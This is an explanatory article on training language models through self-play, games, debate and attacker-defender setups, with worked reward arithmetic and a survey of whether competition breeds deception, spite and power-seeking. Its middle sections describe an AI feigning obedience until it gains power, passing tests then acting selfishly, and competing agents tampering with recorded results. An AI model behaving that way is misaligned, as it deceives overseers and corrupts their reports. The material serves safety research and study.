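# Competitive, self-play and multi-agent training of language models

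## How language models are trained with other agents

Competitive, self-play and multi-agent training improve a language model by having it play, argue, bargain or work with other models and rewarding it based on the outcome. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It first learns to predict existing text. Developers then refine it with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In much of this training, the score comes from a fixed check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. When the score also depends on another agent, the model can gain by predicting, persuading or misleading that agent. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a model more deceptive and more inclined to seek power or mainly makes it a better reasoner, and about how much the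 effect depends on exactly what is rewarded.

Self-play, meaning training with current or earlier copies of the same model, is older than language models. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself and was the first to compete with human experts (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*). AlphaGo and AlphaZero later applied self-play to Go, chess and shogi. Cicero added language, combining a dialogue model with a strategic planner to reach human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022. By mid-2026 OpenAI was running competitive training on the scale of its largest RL runs to teach a model to attack other language models, so that the company could make them more resistant to attack (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

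### One round of reinforcement learning

At any point in training, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. A round of RL begins with a prompt or the opening position of a game. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random, and a program or another model scores each one. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below a baseline, and adjusts the model's weights. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm for reasoning models, a positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one less likely, according to *SmartThinker* (2026).

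GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO does not, according to *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026). Under the standard theory given in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the direction in which the model learns on average.

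Suppose a model plays one deal of a game eight times, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins six. The average score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. The advantage of each play is its score minus this average, which is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for a win and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 for a loss. The eight advantages add up to zero, so each loss, the rarer result, is weighted three times as heavily as each win. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.87 here, which gives +0.58 and −1.73. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants compared in *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026), skips this division.

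If the model had won all eight games, or lost all eight, every advantage would have been zero and it would have learned nothing. If the chance of winning is *p*, the variance of the score is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Evenly matched games therefore provide the most training signal, which matters a good deal when choosing an opponent.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in almost exactly this way on three hidden-role games. These are team games, such as Werewolf, in which a few players must conceal which side they are on. Each update used 36 deals, and the model played every deal eight times. Every statement and vote it made in a playthrough received that playthrough's advantage. When the model won, an honest accusation, a lie and an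 idle remark therefore all became more likely by the same rule. Only over many deals could training favour the moves that help to win. The win-or-loss part of the score did not favour honest ways of winning.

### What another agent changes

An arithmetic problem has a fixed answer, but the result of a move against an opponent depends on how the opponent replies. A message that wins against a credulous player may lose against a suspicious one, so an advantage measures how good an output was against that particular opponent. If the opponent is also learning, the same output may earn a different reward later in training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that ordinary RL treats other agents as part of a fixed environment, an assumption that fails when those agents change in response. Luck adds more noise, since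 one deal may be far easier than another. Piche and colleagues therefore compare only games that share a random seed, so that differences in score reflect how the model played rather than the cards it was dealt.

A model can also play against itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used one set of weights for both players of a two-player game, with a prompt telling the model which player it was. After each game, training makes the winner's outputs more likely and the loser's less likely. The two positions are seldom equal, however. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1 and the first player wins three games in four, the first player averages +0.5 and the second −0.5. With a single baseline of zero, a win by either player counts as +1. Subtracting each player's own average instead gives +0.5 for a first-player win and +1.5 for a second-player win, which is closer to what each achieved.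 The two players' scores always sum to zero, even when the model improves, so developers need outside opponents to measure its progress.

### Three kinds of game

What a model can gain from another agent depends on how their rewards are related. In each table below, the row player's payoff comes first.

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. One player hides a coin in the left or right hand, and the other guesses:

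| | Guess left | Guess right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Hide right** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the prison terms that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use, written as negative payoffs:

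| | Deny | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Deny** | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| **Confess** | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

Each prisoner serves one year less by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and serve seven years each, instead of the two they would have served if both had denied the crime. A game like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

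In a fully cooperative game the players want the same outcome and need only coordinate, like two drivers choosing a side of the road:

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | +1, +1 |

Pure conflict is less common than AI research suggests. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), it occurs almost only in two-player games, because a third player usually gives two of the players a reason to cooperate. In machine-learning papers, 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work were to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Many games also combine conflict with shared interests. In Werewolf, for example, teams compete with each other, but teammates share the same interests.

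A game's category depends on how its players are rewarded, whatever the activity is called. The prisoner's dilemma would become a cooperative game if each prisoner received the sum of both payoffs, because mutual denial would then be worth −4 to each, a lone confession −9 and mutual confession −14. Bargaining games also differ in how competitive their rewards make them. In the negotiation game of Piche and colleagues, both players do well if each coin goes to whoever values it more, while Liu and colleagues scored their negotiation game as a win for one side and a loss for the other.

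### Choosing the opponent

The simplest opponent is the latest copy of the model. It is always available and about equally strong, but training against it can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Developers therefore often keep a buffer of older copies. Zhang and colleagues describe drawing opponents uniformly from every past version, only from a recent window, or with more weight on some copies than on others. One weighting rule favours the copies that beat the current model most often. Another weights each copy by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the model's chance of beating it, and so favours evenly matched games, in which scores vary most.

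A frozen opponent, which does not change during training, may be another language model or a conventional program, such as the players in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), whose methods range from random moves to tree search. Training against a frozen opponent is steadier, but the model may learn that opponent's weaknesses and little else. He and colleagues found this on one side of their games. Their model's win rate as the concealed team rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma-3-27B, the frozen model it had trained against, but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training. Its win rate as the team that had to find the concealed players rose against both.

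Studies disagree on whether language models learn more from self-play or from fixed opponents. He and colleagues trained a model in one seat against a frozen Gemma, and at its best it won 54.4 per cent on games outside the training set. Self-play reached 42.8 per cent on those games and then collapsed near the ninetieth update. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in two-player games, where self-play improved reasoning but training against fixed opponents did not. The studies differ in the number of players, the strength of the fixed opponent and the skills tested, any of which could explain the disagreement.

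Developers can also train a model against a mixed population of opponents. Wallace and colleagues trained their attacking model against varied defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it would search for each defender's weakness instead of memorising one weakness.

Opponents that keep improving can supply a series of ever harder challenges, which Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum. They illustrate it with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia, because each new strategy by one player makes the other's old reply inadequate and forces a new one. In the worked example, an opponent that keeps pace holds the win rate near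 one half and stops the advantages from shrinking to zero. Leibo and colleagues add that the challenges don't always get harder. An autocurriculum can also repeat the same challenges forever, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. A model that forgets how to beat its ancestors can fall into this cycle, which is the reason for the buffer of older copies.

### The setups now in use

| Setup | What earns reward | Opposed interests? |
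|---|---|---|
| Board and card games | Winning | Yes, entirely so with two players |
| Hidden-role games | A win for one's team | Yes between teams, no within them |
| Negotiation | The value of one's share | Partly; entirely if only beating the other side counts |
| Task-setter against solver | Setting tasks of useful difficulty; solving them | Only up to a point |
| Attacker against defender | Causing a failure; resisting it | Yes, though the rewards may not cancel exactly |
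| Debate | Convincing a judge | Yes, between the debaters |
| Teams sharing one reward | The team's result | No |

Some systems include a task-setter that writes problems for a solver, mostly to help it learn rather than to defeat it, and they reward the setter in different ways. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes programming problems and then solves them. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem solved in two of eight attempts is worth 0.75. A program checks the answers, so the solver has nobody to mislead. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by rewarding the setter for the gap between the solver's performance with a hint and without one.

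Attackers and defenders have opposed interests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model played both roles in a zero-sum game. The attacker tried to draw out either a harmful reply or a refusal of a harmless request, so the defender could not win by refusing everything. OpenAI's attacker is a separate model from its defenders. The defenders had to finish their original task as well as resist the attack, so both sides could fail at once. OpenAI then trained its production model, GPT-5.6, on the attacks.

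In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared this with training a single persuader that has no opponent. At the cooperative extreme, *Stronger-MAS* (2025) studies teams with a shared reward. According to Piche and colleagues, most work that trains several language models together has been cooperative.

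Researchers use the term "self-play" loosely. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) defines it as learning with copies of oneself or with "co-evolving counterparts", which includes OpenAI's separate attacker and defenders. The term is also applied to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs, though this isn't really self-play because no second player responds. In task-setting, one model both sets and solves the tasks, so it literally plays itself, but it has no real adversary. Results from self-distillation and task-setting provide little evidence about whether competition makes models deceptive.

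### Ability and disposition

An ability is something a model can do, while a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Strategic deception means causing a false belief in another agent because that belief serves one's objective. A poker program may do this superbly when it bluffs but never have occasion to mislead anyone outside the game. A language model uses the same weights to play a game, answer a medical question and report on its own work, so a habit it acquires in the game could appear in the other tasks. This effect, called spillover, can't be detected from win rates.

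Different tests measure the capability to deceive and the propensity to do so. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) presents a benchmark of capability in which one role, the Jester, has an explicit incentive to deceive. Doing well on it shows that a model can deceive when the rules call for it. *Four Bridges* (2026) tests propensity with a game in which only one agent has information about which room is deadly. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B decided to withhold that information while another player walked towards the danger, and in another run it gave an honest hint. Propensity therefore has to be measured as a rate over many runs, since a single alarming transcript cannot establish it. He et al. measured both capability and propensity, recording wins in the games and then testing the same model in ordinary assistant dialogues that gave it a reason to hide bad news.

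Training can also change a model's abilities without changing its dispositions, or the reverse. For example, a model may become better at lying without lying more often, or start lying constantly while still doing it badly. A weak model may seem honest only because its attempts at deception are too incoherent to be recognised, in which case better language skills alone would raise its measured rate of deception. Opponent modelling, which means inferring another agent's beliefs, goals or next moves, is an ability that a tutor needs as much as a swindler does, whereas power-seeking is a disposition. To show that competition changed a disposition, researchers need to measure it outside the game and compare the result with a control, which is the same starting model after a similar amount of RL on tasks that it does alone.

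## The case that competition breeds deceptive and power-seeking models

One view holds that competitive training changes a model's dispositions as well as its abilities. On this view, a model that has spent long enough outwitting rivals comes to seek advantages over others, even in work where nobody asked it to compete. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and distinguished it from related arguments in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). One of the eight claims is that multi-agent training is "one of the most dangerous ways we might build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's).

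### Ngo's argument

Ngo had in mind agents that learn together for a very long time in a rich simulated world. The argument has four premises:

1. When agents learn alongside one another, much of the pressure on each comes from what the others do, and not only from the reward function.
2. Developers cannot easily penalise bad behaviour in such a world, because its tasks have no real counterpart and it is unclear what good behaviour would be.
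3. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any such world, so training reinforces them again and again.
4. Motives that training has reinforced for a long time survive a short period of later training.

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for how much virtual food it gathers. If others are after the same food, it may gather more by inventing a way to communicate, working out the physics of its world or joining a coalition, even though it isn't directly rewarded for any of these. Ngo expected developers to choose rewards like this deliberately. They wouldn't care about the food itself, but competition for it could produce general intelligence, as it may have done in humans. Humans also deceive, manipulate and seek power, and Ngo thought it plausible that competition with other humans drove the development of many of these traits. Evidence from other primates can help test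 this claim.

The argument depends on bad habits learned in competition persisting through later training, since otherwise developers could train them away. Ngo gives the example of an agent that learned to amass resources because this was reliably useful in competition. Developers then briefly fine-tune it to run a company as its CEO, and they do not want it to amass resources for itself. The agent might drop the goal, or it might conclude that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to "feign obedience until it has more power". It would look like a good CEO in either case. Ngo considered the pretence more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas dropping the goal means undoing what training had reinforced throughout a very long earlier phase.

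The honest CEO and the pretender behave identically during RL fine-tuning, so they earn identical scores. Which one training produces therefore depends on which is easier to reach from the agent's existing weights, and Ngo's count of inferences is an informal guess about that. The supporting analogy is with people, whose basic drives evolved over a very long time and change little in a few years of schooling or work.

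Ngo's argument differs from an older one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that agents with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources as a means to those goals. Bostrom started from an agent that already has goals, while Ngo was concerned with how training gives an agent its goals, which could come to include acquiring resources for their own sake.

Ngo did not endorse all eight claims as stated. He singled out one as poorly explained, the claim that interactions among many well-behaved AIs could be catastrophic after deployment. Another claim was that multi-agent training makes important new safety techniques possible. Ngo also noted that many of the arguments apply to a single agent in a complex environment, where other difficulties could take the place of rivals. He still expected systems trained to answer questions, or to do other limited tasks, to be safer and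 less goal-directed. He was therefore distinguishing narrow tasks from open-ended worlds as much as one agent from several.

### How training could produce spite

Unlike a merely power-seeking agent, a spiteful one would harm others even when they were not in its way. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, has studied how training might produce such an agent. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. The paper's main concern is conflict, because a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as a gain, so it loses less by fighting and has less reason to accept a settlement.

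They describe four routes to spite, and the one most closely tied to competition comes from the reward. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chance of coming top by lowering the other agents' scores. A preference for harming rivals then works as a simple stand-in for the score.

Take two agents, A and B, with 5 points each. A can harm B at a cost of 1 point to itself and 3 points to B, which leaves A with 4 and B with 2. Whether this pays depends on what training rewards:

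| What A's training rewards | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own score | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| A's lead over B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| The two scores added together | 10 | 6 | −4 |

Suppose agents A and B each score 5 if A leaves B alone, but A scores 4 and B scores 2 if A harms B. An agent rewarded for its own score learns to leave B alone, while one rewarded for its lead over B learns to give up a point to harm B. This does not by itself show spite, since A may be harming B only because the lead earns reward. Spite would be a preference for harming B that remained when the lead no longer counted. If A values its own score minus some fraction *s* of B's, it prefers to harm B when 4 − 2*s* is greater than 5 − 5*s*, that is, when *s* is above one third. An agent that adopted even half of the competitive reward's penalty on B's score as its own motive (*s* = 1/2) would therefore still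 give up a point to harm B in a setting with no ranking.

The incentive to harm rivals weakens as their number grows. If A's reward is its own score minus the average of everyone else's, harming one of *n* − 1 rivals changes that reward by 3/(*n* − 1) − 1. This is +2 with two players, +0.5 with three, zero with four and negative with more. Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the general point that a tournament between two ranked participants is fully zero-sum, but in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is seldom an important rival. The incentive can return if only two entrants can realistically win and can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that it matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others without losing much oneself, and more in complex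 games.

GRPO's advantage is also a relative score, but it does not create this incentive, because a model's attempts at a task cannot lower each other's scores. The incentive appears only when the reward itself depends on doing better than an agent that the model can affect.

Selection can also favour spite because it is useful as a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known to prefer a crash to losing will make others swerve, so selection can favour drivers who really have that preference. This works only if opponents can tell that the preference is there. In the game-theoretic models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour preferences about other agents' welfare when nobody can observe those preferences.

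The two remaining routes to spite do not require a competitor in training. A model may imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, or who see a negotiation as more of a zero-sum contest than it is. Or a useful habit may generalise badly. Human vengeance probably evolved as a deterrent, yet in laboratory games people take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. Macé and colleagues describe a comparable case for AI, in which several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If nobody defects during training, the punishment never happens, and nothing corrects it for being far too harsh. So finding a spiteful model would not by itself show that competition made it spiteful.

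Macé and colleagues are unsure how much training history matters. One possibility is that a model first picks up a loose set of motives that happen to earn reward, and these later harden into a stable goal, which the model protects by behaving well in training. Early competition could permanently affect such a model. The other possibility is that only the final objective and the network's built-in leanings matter, regardless of the order of training. Competitive rewards could then produce spite only if they were part of that objective. Ngo's CEO fits the first possibility. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone could reduce spite in a model whose goals had already gone wrong, but they think some changes to training would take little enough effort to be worth trying.

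### Selection after training

Competition also affects which finished models spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that companies and armed forces will keep copying and adapting whichever AI agents serve them best, and that this is enough for natural selection. Selection needs variation among agents, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better and more firms will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to.

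Small differences in behaviour are enough for selection to change a population over many generations. Suppose 1 per cent of agents bend the rules, and in each generation firms copy them 10 per cent more often than the rest. After 50 generations, the agents that bend the rules make up 54 per cent of the population. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short. He also doubts that testing would stop the process, because an intelligent agent could behave well until it had passed the tests and act selfishly after its release.

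Hendrycks's argument describes a different mechanism from self-play. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, compares the adjustment of a model's weights to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, users and regulators to natural selection. Hendrycks's argument would apply even to a population of models that had never trained with another agent. It supports the claim that competition among AI developers is dangerous, but it is not a reason to train models on mathematics problems rather than on Werewolf, a game that involves deception.

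Selection doesn't always favour selfish models, either. The survey describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had groups of identical language models play a repeated social dilemma and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Claude groups kept cooperating at a rate of about 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-4 groups began near 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60. The same selection pressure led to different results depending on the models' initial dispositions.

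### A testable definition of power-seeking

People who hold this view use "power-seeking" for anything from taking territory in a game to overthrowing human control. A narrower term, "power-oriented disposition", is easier to test. It means a tendency, across many situations, to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from control beyond what the assigned task requires. Evidence for it has to come from tasks where a model can gain power but doesn't need to. Capturing cities in a strategy game doesn't count, because the rules reward it.

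Researchers could test whether competition breeds power-seeking by asking a competitively trained model to sort the files in one folder and letting it request any level of access, up to control of the whole computer. They would record how often it takes more than the folder, and whether it gives up the extra access when asked. They would repeat this with other jobs and other kinds of power, such as a larger budget or authority over other agents. Some models will ask for too much out of caution, so the rate is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a model trained on solitary tasks. If competition breeds power-seeking, the competitively trained model should overreach more often, and equal rates would count against the view.

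Ngo's CEO would pass most such tests by pretending. Some trials therefore need to give the model good reason to believe that no person or system is checking, grading or monitoring its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends such traps to catch agents that betray others when they think they are unwatched. A sufficiently capable model might recognise the trap, as Hendrycks warns, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

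### Replies made at the time

One commenter on Ngo's posts objected that honesty also arose among interacting humans, so the evolutionary analogy does not favour deception in particular. Another replied that honesty evolved where groups benefited from it and could punish lying, and that a model learning alone among people who don't adapt to it faces no such pressure. This commenter also expected deception to win among AIs, unless something selected for group success.

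The biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene. On average, ten rescues then save five copies of the gene and lose one, so the gene spreads. Although both players in self-play have exactly the same weights, the usual update does not favor this kind of altruism, because it credits each player's moves with that player's score alone. A move that helps the other copy earns nothing, so shared weights do not produce cooperation unless the players also share some of the reward.

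Another reply was that models can learn to deceive without competing. The first commenter wondered whether a system trained to please human graders would be more or less deceptive than one trained among other agents, and leaned towards optimism. Hendrycks's paper gives a reason to be less optimistic. When a model knows more than its graders, they reward it for what they believe to be true, which can teach it to say what they expect to hear. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, found deception both with and without competitive training. It judged deception especially likely when developers train a system to win games with a social element, such as Diplomacy or poker. But it also found general-purpose language models deceiving people in several ways, including sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The case against competition therefore has to show that competition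 leads to more deception than ordinary training does.

As a safeguard, Ngo proposed putting human instructions into the simulated world and rewarding obedience heavily, so that obedience itself became a core motive. A commenter objected that agents which already cared about survival and resources would learn to obey only because it served those ends, as in the CEO example. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that starting obedience training earlier would help, perhaps 20 per cent of the way through instead of 99 per cent. Another reader argued that competition would give agents a reason to fake instructions. If agents obeyed a voice from the sky, a rival could climb a tree and shout "bring food", so the survivors would be those that distrusted any instruction not in exactly the familiar form.

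### The argument applied to language models

Recent papers have repeated the argument with more conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that competitive training could select for vengefulness, dishonesty and spite, for example when developers choose agents by relative performance or set several agents to control the same limited resource. It lists two questions as largely unanswered: whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict than absolute ones, and whether any such effect survives fine-tuning. *AI Deception* (2025), a different survey from the 2023 one with the same short title, says that deception is brought out by three kinds of pressure, which come from instructions, attackers and interaction with other agents.

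*The Missing Half* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, trained in parallel on programming tasks and competed to be the final winner. The researchers checked whether the agents tampered with their own or their rivals' recorded results. Averaged over ten repetitions, the agent with the highest starting accuracy tampered least, and the two weaker starters tampered substantially more. The researchers attribute this to the leader's weaker incentive to cheat. The result is consistent with the view that rivalry encourages cheating, but a model that is failing at a task on its own also has a reason to falsify its results. Because all three agents were competing, the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

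*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid against one another and revise their strategies over repeated rounds. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". The results from before the agents revised their strategies are less one-sided. Explicit permission to deceive made agents deceive more often but did not make them more successful. In one comparison, strong models without extended reasoning won 80 per cent of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when they allowed it. If lying does not help an agent win, rewarding it for winning would not encourage it to lie more.

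Ngo's premises assumed agents that learn nearly everything from one another, and some apply to language models better than others. The premise that other agents create pressure does not require an untrained network, because RL makes rewarded moves more likely in any network. The premise about resources and coalitions requires an environment where agents can accumulate something. Many current games end after one deal, and the winner's chips don't carry over. The premise fits long-running tasks better, because an agent can keep money, access or allies from one day to the next.

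The premise about persistence changes most, because it assumed that competition would be the long first phase of training, whereas a language model spends that phase reading human text. Piche and colleagues point out that earlier multi-agent research used agents with no prior knowledge, which drifted towards short-sighted selfishness, while language models start with human-like norms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist later training and revert to tendencies they learned from text. This supports Ngo's claim that early motives last, but a language model's early motives come from human writing, and the effects of a short period of competition might fade as easily as his CEO's lessons did. In 2020, Ngo thought GPT-3 came closest to his picture of long pretraining followed by brief fine-tuning, though he was unsure whether it was useful to speak of its having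 motivations.

Human writing is not a safe starting point, however, since it is full of lying and revenge. CLR's more recent *A Case for Model Persona Research* treats spite and sadism as parts of personas, bundles of traits that occur together in a model's training text and that later training can bring out. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it malicious in general. If games work the same way, a modest amount of reward for cruelty might be enough to bring out a persona the model had already learned, without a long period of competition to build up spite. This is a quicker route to the danger Ngo described, but it assumes that later training has large effects, whereas his argument assumed small ones. The CLR researchers concede that strong enough RL might make some tendencies unavoidable whatever persona a model starts with, which would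 bring back something close to the original argument.

The most direct test of the spite hypothesis is to train a language model by RL on constant-sum games, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total, and then look for spite in other settings. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the group had run such an investigation but had not yet published it.

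## The case that competition builds reasoning and safety

Researchers who train language models on zero-sum games usually want better reasoning, and they see an opponent mainly as a source of problems. People have to write and check mathematics exercises, which eventually become too easy for the model, whereas a game program determines the winner automatically and a copy of the model gets harder to beat as the model improves. On this view, the model learns skills it can use outside the game, such as working through cases or weighing odds, without also learning to be competitive. A related argument for safety is that an adversary rewarded for finding faults should expose harmful replies and false answers that a fixed test would miss.

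### Learning to reason from three small games

Later work on reasoning through games mostly builds on SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues last revised in March 2026. It uses tic-tac-toe, where both players see everything; Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting; and a negotiation game in which the players trade resources that they value differently. Training repeats four steps:

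1. A program picks a game and sets it up.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and a move as one player, then does the same as the other. The program reads only the moves.
3. When the game ends, the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, or both score 0 for a draw. Nothing earlier in the game earns reward.
4. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each player's score and updates the shared network.

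The baseline is a running average of past scores, kept separately for each game and each seat. After a game with score *R*, the baseline *b* becomes α*b* + (1 − α)*R*. Suppose α is 0.9 and the first player at tic-tac-toe has averaged +0.5. A loss, scored −1, moves the baseline to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the losing player's text receives an advantage of −1 − 0.35 = −1.35. Correcting for the benefit of moving first was essential. Without separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent, whereas with them it rose from 40 to 47.

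Liu and colleagues then tested five models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, none of which appeared in training. They also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
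| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained 8 points or more were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama, which had been, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. Some of the large gains may therefore come from abilities that ordinary post-training would also bring out.

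Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to find out which habits carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve betting. These habits became more common as the scores rose, but the labels can't show that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

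### Cooperative games and generated games

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game, training on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players share one score and see each other's cards but not their own. They kept a separate baseline for each role and judged each turn by the rewards that came after it, so a hint in Hanabi gets credit only for cards played later. The role baselines mattered less in Hanabi, where both players earn about the same.

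They started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, and tested it on seven sets of questions. It answered alone, in a system where copies debate, and in a system where copies cooperate:

| Trained on | Alone | Debating | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
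| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained only on Hanabi never had an adversary, yet it improved in all three settings. It cooperated as well as the model trained on poker, but both models trained on a single competitive game beat it in debate. These differences are small. The largest gain that Yuan and colleagues report is ten points on AIME, a mathematics competition, which amounts to three more correct answers out of thirty.

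The trained models also became better at working with others. In the debating system, failures such as ignoring another agent's contribution or drifting off the task fell by 11.5 per cent. The Hanabi player used opponent modelling to cooperate. It had learned to infer why a partner gave a particular hint, and it later reasoned that a collaborator who had given an answer without ending the conversation might be unsure.

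SPIRAL used only three games, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write more. The model fills in the rules inside a template whose scoring code it cannot change. A model from another family then writes its own version from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 new games. Together with the three from SPIRAL and their variations, they made 336 variants.

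With so many variants, the model plays each one too rarely for a running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore combine the other results from the same game and seat in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's features:

*b* = (*K*ȳ + κ*m*) / (*K* + κ)

Here *K* is the number of other plays, ȳ is their average score, *m* is the prediction and κ is the prediction's weight. With four other plays averaging 0.5, a prediction of 0.1 and κ = 4, the baseline is (2 + 0.4) / 8 = 0.3. A win then has an advantage of 0.7, before adjusting for how strong the position was at each move.

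Before any self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games. Imitation raised its score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent, and self-play then raised it to 64.9, so imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Self-play with SPIRAL's simpler baseline added only 0.2 points.

### Does the gain need an opponent?

The controls show that not just any reward improves reasoning. Some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are nearly random, so Liu and colleagues trained one against an opponent that moved at random, and its training collapsed. Against a fixed Gemini model, the win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but the reasoning gains levelled off once the trained model had found weaknesses in its opponent to exploit. In self-play, the win rate stayed between 50 and 53 per cent while reasoning kept improving. Yuan and colleagues also found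 that training against fixed opponents produced narrow players. Their poker specialist trained this way scored zero on every other game, though they did not test it on mathematics.

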